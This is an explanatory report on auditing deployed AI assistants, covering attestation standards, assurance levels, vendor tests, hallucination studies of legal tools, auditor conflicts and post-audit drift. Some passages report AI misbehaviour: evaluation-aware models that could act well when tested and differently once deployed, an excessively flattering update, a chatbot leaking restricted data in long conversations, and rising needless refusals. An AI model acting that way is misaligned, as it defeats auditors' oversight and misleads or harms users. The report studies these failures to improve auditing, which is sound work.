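Most audits of assistants resemble what accountants call agreed-upon procedures engagements. The client and the auditor agree on what to test, the auditor tests it, and the client receives a list of results. SSAE No. 19, the accounting standard for these engagements, lets the accountant help develop the procedures during the work, as long as the client acknowledges before the report is issued that they suit its purpose. The deployers and testers in the Singapore pilot worked similarly.

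Two sentences that might appear in the report on the returns assistant show the difference between a finding and an opinion:

- "We held 300 simulated conversations about late returns with version 14 of the assistant, and two reviewers found no promise of a refund in the transcripts."
- "The returns assistant complies with the late-returns clause."

The sentence about the 300 conversations is a finding. Someone else can check it against the transcripts, and it remains true even if real customers write differently. SSAE No. 19 requires procedures that should produce reasonably consistent findings, and the shop's contract helps because it gives examples of what counts as a promise. A clause such as "uses a warm tone" would probably not meet that requirement.

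The sentence about compliance is an opinion because the clause covers every customer who asks for a late return. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the test conversations resemble real ones, that the tested copy matches the live assistant and that the judge works. Gathering that evidence would be an examination, most likely a direct one under section 206. The upper bound can appear in either kind of report. An auditor can list "no failures in 300, which gives a bound of 1% if the conversations were independent" as a finding, but "fewer than 1% of customers will receive a false promise" is an opinion.

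An auditor who has only run tests should report what the tests found. The statement "we found no evidence that the assistant makes false promises" resembles the conclusion of a review, and many readers would find it reassuring, but an auditor could write it after testing 300 conversations or only three.

A client may object that it hired an expert to reach a verdict, and a small shop may not know how to interpret a list of findings. The auditor can examine the one or two clauses where failure would be expensive, give an opinion on those, and report only findings on the others. This costs more than reporting findings alone, but the shop pays for an opinion only on the clauses where it needs one.

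### The changes proposed in the United States

In February and March 2026, the Auditing Standards Board published drafts that would revise these standards. AICPA (2026) said the revisions were needed partly to deal with sustainability information and other emerging areas. The only new subject-specific sections are on sustainability, so an accountant who examined an AI assistant would still use the general sections.

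The drafts would drop the term "review evidence", because evidence in a review differs from evidence in an examination only in quantity. They would also make explicit that an accountant doing a review does not have to obtain evidence that the information is accurate and complete, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). For the returns assistant, a reviewer might therefore work from the shop's own conversation logs without testing whether any were missing, while an examiner would have to test this.

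In a review, an accountant must do more than ask questions, even when the subject isn't numerical and comparing figures is impracticable. A review of an AI assistant therefore could not consist only of interviews with its engineers.

The drafts also cover missing evidence, such as tool logs that a vendor refuses to show. An accountant doing a review could then qualify the conclusion or decline to give one, and should withdraw where practicable if the possible effects are both material and pervasive. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. This seems right for assistants too, since a client could otherwise avoid a bad finding by withholding a log.

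The accounting firm Grant Thornton warns in its *Comment* that some of the work the drafts would require in reviews could diminish the distinction between limited and reasonable assurance. GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, is similarly concerned that the extra procedures in the proposed sustainability reviews might lead readers to believe that these reviews offer more assurance than others. GAO says the accountant should perform an examination if a review doesn't give enough assurance. Readers of AI audits are probably in a worse position, because many reports on assistants don't state any level of assurance.

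If the board adopts the drafts, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University propose a method that covers both how an organisation built its system and how the system performs. They define an audit as an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, to determine what is wrong. They treat audits as one element of assurance, which examines both the outcomes and the process behind them throughout the system's life and aims to help the organisation improve.

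Kim and colleagues say they borrow this distinction from business accounting, but the AICPA uses the terms differently. For the AICPA, assurance is the confidence an accountant obtains, and an ordinary audit of financial statements gives reasonable assurance. A buyer who receives an "assurance report" on an assistant should therefore ask which meaning the writer intended.

The framework has four components. A responsibility matrix sets out how much each group, from leaders and developers to users and affected communities, should be involved at each stage of the system's life. An interview protocol provides questions for each group. A maturity matrix rates process and outcome as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. A report template turns the ratings into recommendations and an overall grade.

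The lowest overall grade is for inadequate access to perform the evaluation, and the next lowest is for a system that the assessor could evaluate but that falls short of baseline expectations. Audits of AI assistants could usefully make the same distinction. If an auditor with no-box access can't test a clause about which records the assistant opened, the report should show neither a pass nor a failure for that clause.

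Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, neither of them a conversational assistant. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already withdrawn it. They interviewed four employees and learned that the firm had built the tool partly because leaders wanted to show activity in AI. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it. They interviewed seven people there, and one user complained of having no way to find out about the model's downstream effects on people.

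They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, after a ten-minute presentation of the framework. Most found it comprehensive and expected professionals to be able to use it. One said repeatedly that it was too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer in the car industry could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

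This evidence supports the claim that trained people can carry out the interviews and that the interviews find real organisational problems, but it does not show that the grades are accurate. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the trials barely tested the ratings of outcomes. They also used the interviews at the private firm to design the maturity matrix and then applied the matrix to the same system, which is a weak test. The six experts came from the team's contacts and their referrals, and judged a framework they had not used. Nobody checked whether two assessors would give the same system the same grade, or whether any system improved afterwards. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that proving effectiveness would need a randomised study over time. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored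 by the accounting firm PwC, which has a commercial interest in assurance work.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading developers. It also gives its own cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and evidence | What could still escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
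| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access to several versions of one system and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
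| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these developers. When the proposal was published, AAL-3 looked very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The proposal acknowledges that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

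Much of the scheme is irrelevant to a shop's chatbot. A shop has no secret training runs to detect, and few would pay $300,000 to test a returns assistant. Many audits of assistants would also not qualify for AAL-1, which normally involves access to several versions of the system, the ability to switch filters on and off, and some internal documents. The testers of the insurer's road-safety chatbot had none of these.

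But the levels are a useful model for wording. Each comes with an example conclusion and an account of what it can't detect. The AAL-1 example describes a three-week evaluation with API access that found no evidence of one specific ability, so a reader can judge how far to trust the conclusion. A report on an assistant could likewise state, for instance, that its tests would not have caught false promises in languages other than English.

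The levels also differ in where the evidence comes from. At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements, and at AAL-2 mainly on evidence gathered directly. In an assistant audit, the shop may tell the auditor that the staging environment matches the live assistant, or the auditor may compare the two. A report should state which happened, because if the shop was mistaken, all the tests were run on a system that no customer uses.

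*Frontier AI Auditing* warns against "portfolio blindness", which is judging a company by its most visible system. Even a small deployer can have this problem. If a shop runs one assistant on its website and another on its telephone line, a report on the website assistant is no evidence about the telephone assistant. A report should also state its validity conditions, the facts on which its conclusions depend, such as the model version.

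### The proposed ISO/IEC standard for testing

Singapore's proposed standard for benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is meant to make different testers' results easier to reproduce and compare. Enterprise Singapore describes it as the first international standard of its kind. It builds on IMDA's testing guide and on the sandbox for private audits.

As of 20 April 2026, the ISO/IEC committee on AI was due to discuss the proposed standard that week at a meeting in Singapore, with more than 35 national bodies expected. The proposal still had to go through drafting and national votes before publication, so an auditor could not yet claim to conform to it. The announcement covers methods but not pass marks. Such a standard could help two auditors test the returns assistant in the same way, but the shop would still have to decide how many false promises to tolerate.

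### Who may rely on a private report

Accountants often restrict who may use a report. *AT Section 201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, restricts the use of a report on agreed-upon procedures to the specified parties. These parties help decide the procedures and take responsibility for whether the procedures are sufficient. Outsiders did not agree to the procedures, so they have no basis for relying on the results.

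The AICPA relaxed this rule for its own engagements with SSAE No. 19. Journal of Accountancy gives the example of a landlord who hires an accountant to check the maintenance costs that tenants share. Previously, the tenants could use the report only if the accountant got them to agree in advance that the procedures were sufficient. Now the landlord's acknowledgement is enough, and the accountant may issue the report for general use. The tenants must decide for themselves whether the procedures meet their needs, and the report must include a warning that it may not suit any other purpose.

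When a vendor shows a business an audit report on an assistant, the vendor has approved the tests, possibly with other customers in mind. The buyer should check whether the tests covered its own kind of use, and whether the agreement between vendor and auditor lets anyone else rely on the report. If it doesn't, the buyer may have no claim against the auditor over findings that turn out to be wrong.

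The public usually sees even less. Supkis Cheek says that most people who present AI evaluations to customers produce a short summary modelled on SOC 3, the public version of an accountant's report on a service provider's controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a public summary state the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and that the auditor confirm in writing that the summary is fair. Otherwise, a client can quote its best result and leave out the rest.

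A badge on a website leaves out nearly everything in the audit report. The shop could truthfully put "Independently tested" beside the returns assistant whether it had passed all four clauses or had failed two and never been repaired. Customers could not learn from the badge which clauses the auditor tested, on which version, or with how many conversations.

Confidentiality explains some of this, since publishing the test questions would spoil them for the next audit and publishing the system prompt might help attackers. It does not justify publishing only a badge, because the shop could also publish the wording of each clause, the dates and version tested, the number of conversations, the failures in each round and the upper bounds without revealing any test question.

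## Vendor-run tests, independence and access

A buyer could also rely on the vendor's own tests instead of an outside audit. The vendor has probably tested the assistant more than any auditor will, and its results come free with the product. The usual objection is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, said in a workshop talk summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

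### The argument against the vendor's own tests

The objection doesn't assume that anyone lies. It rests on five choices that the vendor makes before a buyer sees a number:

1. The vendor picks the questions, and it has probably spent months tuning the assistant on similar ones.
2. The vendor picks the configuration. It may test its best model on a tidy set of demonstration documents, while the fictional shop with the 30-day returns rule will run a cheaper model on its own untidy ones.
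3. The vendor picks the judge and defines an error.
4. The vendor sets the threshold, possibly after seeing the results.
5. The vendor decides which results to publish.

A vendor that makes all five choices in its own favour can get a good score for a mediocre assistant, so a buyer can learn little from the score. Selective publication probably misleads buyers the most, because they can allow for the questions, settings, judge and threshold if the vendor discloses them, but not for results they never hear about.

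Although a buyer can't rely on the published figure, the vendor's tests may still be excellent. Vendors can read the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the tool logs. They can rerun their tests after every change, while an auditor may come only once. They can also trace a wrong refund to an outdated document and fix it the same afternoon. Commenters quoted in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, valued internal assessments for finding risks and for giving independent evaluators something to verify. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, likewise presents outside assessments as a complement to internal ones. Its members have an interest in that view, but it seems sound for engineering purposes.

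A sensible arrangement is for the vendor to test constantly and for an outside auditor to rerun a sample of those tests, add questions the vendor hasn't seen and check that the published figure includes all the results. This costs less than repeating every test, but it only works if the vendor gives the auditor access to its records.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

The best-documented case of outsiders checking a vendor's claim concerns AI assistants for lawyers. LexisNexis advertised that its Lexis+ AI delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieving documents before answering reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's assistant "to nearly zero", but neither company published evidence for its claim.

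For *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal questions by hand and registered them before testing. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and the general-purpose model GPT-4, then had people read the answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They classed refusals and answers without citations separately as "incomplete".

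Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's assistant was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on about 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The specialised tools therefore hallucinated less than the general one, but they performed much worse than advertised.

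The advertisement could be literally true and still mislead. When asked about the opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real case and attributed it to him. The citation was "hallucination-free" in a narrow sense, because the case existed and the link worked. A buyer who copied LexisNexis's wording into an expected-behaviour contract would have counted that answer as a pass.

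The labelling was fairly reliable. A second labeller agreed with the original verdict on 85.4% of answers, with a kappa of 0.77. With about 200 questions, chance could shift a rate of 33% by six or seven points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between Westlaw and Lexis. But the researchers chose questions that would expose weaknesses, so these rates don't measure how often the tools fail in a lawyer's ordinary work.

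The vendors disputed the findings, partly over which product the researchers had tested. The first version of the study, posted in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI, which answers from practice guides, because Thomson Reuters had not given the researchers access to the Westlaw assistant. Critics fairly objected that nobody would use Ask Practical Law AI for case-law research. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and within days the researchers published a new version in which the Westlaw assistant hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools.

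Thomson Reuters answered that its internal tests showed a lower rate, and put accuracy at about 90% for the way customers used its tool. Both figures could be right, since customers may ask easier questions. But the company kept its questions and scoring private, so outsiders could not check. LexisNexis had meanwhile released a second version of its tool and said it promised hallucination-free linked citations, "not perfection".

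Both companies have since launched newer assistants, and the 2024 figures don't show how those perform. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) discusses the study alongside *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court in April 2026 found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief can't establish a failure rate, but it does show that the fault the researchers described, a real source attached to a false statement, had not disappeared.

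### Later tests, and the right to withdraw

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, has since run larger comparisons with the vendors' cooperation. Its first legal report, in February 2025, compared several assistants with practising lawyers on tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Harvey, a legal assistant, scored highest on five of the six tasks it entered. Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw, as LexisNexis did. A second report, in October 2025, covered legal research. Three specialised tools and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for the lawyers. The report did not include the Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis research tools.

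When vendors cooperate, the tester gets proper access and there is no argument over which product it tested, but the sample of products is biased because vendors can decline or withdraw. Suppose ten equally good assistants each have a true accuracy of 75%, and each vendor withdraws if its assistant scores below that on 200 questions. Luck alone would lift the average published score to about 77%. Vendors who know that their assistant is weak and stay out cause a larger distortion, and readers can't estimate its size. Testers could limit it by listing every vendor they invited and every one that withdrew after seeing a score.

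Williams (2026) reports in *From Process to Evidence* that courts expect lawyers to understand the limits of their AI tools, but the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Williams adds that existing studies measure how often particular tools fail at a single point in time, but not how serious the errors are or how easily a lawyer would catch them.

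### The Texas settlement

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. If it advertises such figures again, it must explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor substantiate them.

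The claim would have been very hard to support by testing. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, all checked by a competent reader. The word "severe" also leaves the vendor to decide which errors count. The attorney general published no competing rate, so the settlement is not evidence of how often the software erred, but it does show that a vendor can face legal trouble over a claimed error rate as well as over a bad answer. The duty to publish the definition and the method would be a good one for every vendor.

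### Access is separate from independence

Thomson Reuters had complete access to its assistant but was not independent of it. The Stanford researchers were independent, but at first they couldn't get access to the right product. A buyer needs to ask about both access and independence, because more of one doesn't bring more of the other.

Writers on auditing usually describe four levels of access, although they draw the lines in different places. Applied to an assistant, the levels are roughly these:

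| Access | What the auditor can do | A clause it is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| No-box | Read final answers through the channel customers use | Says that it is an AI when a user asks |
| Black-box | Send any input through a programming connection, and restart or repeat conversations freely, but see only outputs | Makes the same decision however the user words the request |
| Grey-box | Also see some of the workings, such as the system prompt, retrieved passages, tool logs or word probabilities | Never opens another customer's order |
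| White-box | See everything, including source code and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) | Erases a customer's details from its memory on request |

The best-known case for deeper access is *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. They argue that an auditor who sees only outputs can't study the parts of a system separately, may draw misleading conclusions from the inputs it happens to try, and learns little about how to fix a failure. An auditor with the weights can calculate attacks instead of guessing at them, and can retrain the model slightly to bring out abilities that don't normally appear. They also want auditors to see documentation, data and the company's internal test results. They respond to the objection that this would leak secrets by suggesting that auditors could run their methods remotely,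 or on the company's premises, without taking a copy of the model.

A newer argument concerns models that can recognise a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates advanced models, warns that a model capable of deception could behave well during evaluation and differently once deployed, and concludes that outside evaluators need white-box access. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its reasoning holds up, because collecting more outputs doesn't help if they are staged.

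Most of this is excessive for a shop's chatbot. The shop usually rents its model from a developer and couldn't hand over the weights. Its contract mostly concerns what customers read, which the auditor can see directly in the outputs. The auditor can check three of the returns assistant's four clauses from outputs alone, because it sets up the test orders and so knows the purchase dates. Checking the transfer clause requires the system's log. Grey-box access would therefore meet most deployers' needs, and the logs are far more useful than the weights.

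Outputs can also be insufficient when an assistant leaves something out. Williams distinguishes a false citation, which a reader can look up, from a relevant case the assistant failed to mention. Nothing in the answer points to the missing case, so a reviewer has to redo the research to notice it. An auditor can repeat the research without extra access, but must pay for an expert's time on every question.

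### A companion that seemed to remember

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe a fault that users couldn't have found. They built a companion called Lita that started conversations on the workplace messaging service Slack, and ran it for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita kept facts about each person, a model of their habits, and a first-person narrative of how it was changing. When a new observation resembled an existing entry in the habits or the narrative, the software was supposed to merge the two and increase its confidence.

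That step never ran because the software compared entries by splitting them into words at the spaces, and the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. The store behind Lita's picture of its users discarded 73.6% of its observations. Afterwards the nine colleagues rated Lita's memory of earlier conversations at 67% of the scale and its understanding of their interests at about the midpoint. Ikeda and Ishikawa needed the source code and the complete record of what the software had written to its memory to find the fault.

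The users rated Lita's memory for facts well, and that part did work. Only one of the nine agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations, the claim that depended on the broken code. Nine colleagues of the builders are too few for a general conclusion about users, but the study does show that replies can make a contract clause such as "learns the customer's preferences over time" look satisfied while the code that should do the learning is broken. It is also good evidence for the vendor's side of the argument, because the people who found the bug had built the system. They found it four months after preparing the questionnaire about Lita's character, and they published it, which many vendors would not have done.

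### Are black-box failure rates lower bounds?

A failure rate measured from outside is not necessarily a minimum, because deeper access could lower the rate as well as raise it. A list of confirmed faults can only grow. If a person has confirmed that the assistant promised a refund on day 40, the logs will not change that finding.

It isn't generally true of a rate, because a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures. Ikeda and Ishikawa used a language model to decide whether pairs of Lita's memories were redundant. Two people checked a sample without seeing the model's verdicts, and where they agreed, they confirmed only 7 of the 17 pairs it had flagged. Judging customer service is a different task, but if a judge did as badly on the shop's valid-returns clause and flagged 17 conversations in 300, the reported rate would be 5.7%, over the clause's 3% limit, while the confirmed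 rate would be 2.3%, under the limit.

An auditor who can't see the passages a chatbot retrieved, as with the insurer's road-safety chatbot, may wrongly flag a claim that those passages support. Difficult questions also push the measured error rate above what customers will experience, as they probably did for the legal tools.

An auditor can produce a valid lower bound on the failure rate if a person confirms every flagged failure, the questions come from the stated population, and the calculation allows for chance. For example, 12 confirmed failures in 300 independent conversations is a rate of 4%, with a 95% lower bound of about 2.3%. Failures that the judge missed, and breaches that leave no trace in the replies, can then only make the true rate higher.

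### The paid auditor's own conflict

Hiring an outside auditor doesn't remove all five of the choices that weaken a vendor's tests, because the client still controls the clauses and the report. The client also pays the fee and may hire the firm again next year.

California legislators faced the same problem with evaluators of advanced AI models. In September 2026 the governor signed one law on standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. State assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and companies. Many assessors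 are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that this puts them at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess.

Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency hesitated to award the top rating, the bank could take the package to another. Government recognition of the agencies did not solve this problem. An agency that refused to give the rating a bank wanted lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later. Scholl grants that bad auditors sometimes lose business when their reputation suffers, as when clients deserted Arthur Andersen, the accountants of the collapsed energy company Enron. But the accountants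 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000 after it failed.

The comparison fits some assistant audits much better than others. A shop that commissions tests for its own use before launch would only hurt itself by choosing a lenient auditor. A vendor that wants a report for its sales team is in the same position as the banks, which wanted ratings to help them sell something to other people. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in a law article, observe that AI companies help to design evaluations that also serve as their marketing. Reputation is also a weak check on private audits, because a report that only the client reads can't damage the auditor's reputation. An auditor can have interests beyond its fee, such as the insurance business attached to the AIUC-1 certificate, which a later section covers.

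### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, tries to make paid audits compulsory for software that scores or ranks job applicants. According to Charter Data Privacy's *NYC LL 144 (AEDT)*, an employer that uses such a tool to substantially assist or replace a hiring decision must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to build or use the tool or who have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor, but the employer still picks and pays the auditor.

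In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. It is unknown how many employers were breaking the law, because the law lets each employer decide whether its software counts. An employer with no published audit may be ignoring the law, may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" its decisions.

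*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, helps explain the low numbers. They interviewed 16 people with experience of the scheme and heard that lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their products exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who qualified as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each problem was, but the complaint about data suggests that a legal duty to be audited doesn't by itself give an auditor access.

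Enforcement was weak as well. The city agency could fine employers, but it identified one violation where a New York State Comptroller's audit in December 2025 found 17, according to a compliance guide from GLACIS (2026).

The law is a fair test of compulsory auditing in one respect, since it combined a legal duty, a rule on independence and public summaries. But so few audits appeared that it is poor evidence of whether audits reduce bias. It also covers a simpler question than most assistant audits do. An auditor with the data can calculate selection rates, but a judge has to decide whether an assistant's replies meet a rule such as "never promises a refund the policy does not allow".

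### Proposed remedies

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, cites the New York law as a warning in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The organisation fears that a badly designed scheme would overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the paper also warns that the industry could capture the assessors and that the rules could become "regulatory moats" that keep out smaller competitors.

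The first remedy is therefore to widen the scope of audits. Industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks, and the paper notes that these may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The second remedy is to attach consequences to the results. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and cites the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. For the shop, this would mean agreeing before the audit what happens if a clause fails, such as a delayed launch or a refund from the vendor. New York's law required employers to publish a summary, but not to stop using a tool that did badly.

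Other proposals address auditors' financial ties to developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable firm, and for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, and for a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single institution to handle accreditation and funding. A clearinghouse that assigned and paid auditors would remove the client's main ways of influencing them, provided that the industry didn't come to control the clearinghouse.

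These plans are for the largest AI companies, and a shop buying a test of its returns assistant can't wait for a national institution. The shop can still ask how much of the auditor's income comes from the vendor, and settle the contract clauses and a fee that doesn't depend on the result before testing starts. It can also require the vendor to show it every report from the past year, including those from firms the vendor didn't hire again.

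## Why a passed audit may not describe the assistant in use

Suppose the fictional shop has hired an independent auditor and opened its logs, and the returns assistant has passed all four clauses. The shop will naturally infer that the assistant will treat its customers properly. But the audit only established something about a few hundred conversations that are already over. To draw a conclusion about next month's customers, the shop needs four premises:

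1. The assistant that customers use is the one the auditor tested.
2. The customers resemble the people the auditor simulated.
3. Their conversations run under the same conditions, with the same length, tools and filters.
4. The assistant behaves alike whether or not someone is testing it.

If all four premises are true, the audit's failure rate applies to real use. If one is false, the assistant may still behave well, but the audit is no longer a good reason to think so. Testing firms don't necessarily vouch for these premises. AI Verify Foundation warns buyers that an assessment by a firm it accredits covers the agreed scope at the time of testing, and doesn't cover later updates, differences in deployment or problems with connected third-party systems.

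### Changes to the assistant after the test

Drift is a change in an assistant's behaviour after testing. The shop can cause it in an afternoon by editing an instruction or by adding a tool or a page about the winter sale. Any of these changes can make the assistant fail a clause it passed last week. The shop can at least record them, but it has much less control over the model, which it rents from a supplier.

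Suppliers usually offer a model under two kinds of name. A snapshot is one fixed version. An alias stands for whichever version the supplier currently recommends, so the model behind it can change while the customer's own software stays the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model suppliers disclose. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a list of the snapshots their aliases stood for. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, changed the model behind its alias deepseek-chat across ten releases in 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the supplier's published safety tests. The study relied on public information, so it does not show how often suppliers change models without disclosing it.

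A developer can update an assistant before an audit of it is finished. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its documentation on 22 September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes an update to both, dated 7 October. Many audits in the Singapore pilot took two to four weeks, so an audit of that length could have started on one version and finished on another.

The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not. A shop that moved its assistant from OpenAI's service to Azure might see more refusals without changing the model or the instructions.

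Filters can also hide a change in the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes biological misuse tests on several configurations of one OpenAI model. With the biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. The configurations with full safeguards had refused throughout, so someone who tested only those would have missed the change. The returns assistant could similarly pass its audit because an output filter catches its mistakes, then start failing when an engineer loosens the filter.

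### Measured changes in behaviour

In the best-known early measurement, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews later work of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice in 2026, two months apart and under the same alias, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The review notes that none of these studies reports the smallest change its method could detect.

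A snapshot is safer than an alias, but its behavior may still change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly a GPT-4o evaluator shaped the preferences of AI agents that adapt to feedback. In May 2026, all eight runs showed a strong effect. In June, eight runs of the same procedure on the same dated snapshot showed no effect. The study calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, which is too confident because a change in the supplier's serving software or default settings might have had the same effect. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but this is a single case.

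*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a subtler change in a Claude model, although Anthropic documents the model's name as referring to a fixed version. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same. The model used its optional reasoning step in 59% of runs in June, and in every run in the configuration the researchers later recovered. The weights may not have changed. An auditor who compared only an overall score might have missed the shift.

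These studies used unusual tests, and none of them measured customer service. A more ordinary example is the November 2026 update to ChatGPT, when OpenAI replaced the model behind everyday chat with GPT-6.2 for paying users, including companies on its Business and Enterprise plans. In OpenAI's own tests, the new model kept to the safety rules for teenagers in 91–94% of cases, up from 77–80%, according to *OpenAI переводит ChatGPT на GPT-6.2, но пока не для всех* (2026), a Russian news report. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish report on the same release, reports that needless refusals of legitimate requests rose slightly on difficult questions. A company that had audited ChatGPT as an internal adviser the week before would have had a report on the old model.

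Updates can also go wrong in ways nobody thought to test. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

### Customers the auditor didn't simulate

Even if the assistant never changes, its users may differ from the test population. Suppose all 300 simulated customers in the late-returns test wrote in English, and the assistant wrongly promises a refund in 0.5% of English conversations. If one real customer in ten writes in another language, and the assistant makes the same mistake in 8% of those conversations, the overall rate is 1.25%. That is above the shop's 1% limit, although the English test was accurate. An English-only test cannot show the error rate in other languages, so the auditor has to test each language that customers use or exclude it from the conclusion.

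Distressed users are harder to simulate, because the important fact may not appear in any one message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which the user's intention becomes clear only from the whole conversation. OpenAI tested the model alone and again with a safeguard that combines warning signs across a user's conversations. A deployer that builds its own assistant on the model may not have that safeguard, so the better result may not apply to its product.

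OpenAI warns that its hardest tests, many of which it builds from real conversations that earlier models handled badly, don't show how often failures happen in normal use.

### Different conditions

Real conversations often run longer than test conversations. The CityInsights chatbot, for example, leaked restricted data only after several legitimate questions. The reversal that Kirgis and colleagues measured also concerned long conversations. If the auditor stops every test after five turns, the result is not evidence of how the assistant behaves at turn 40.

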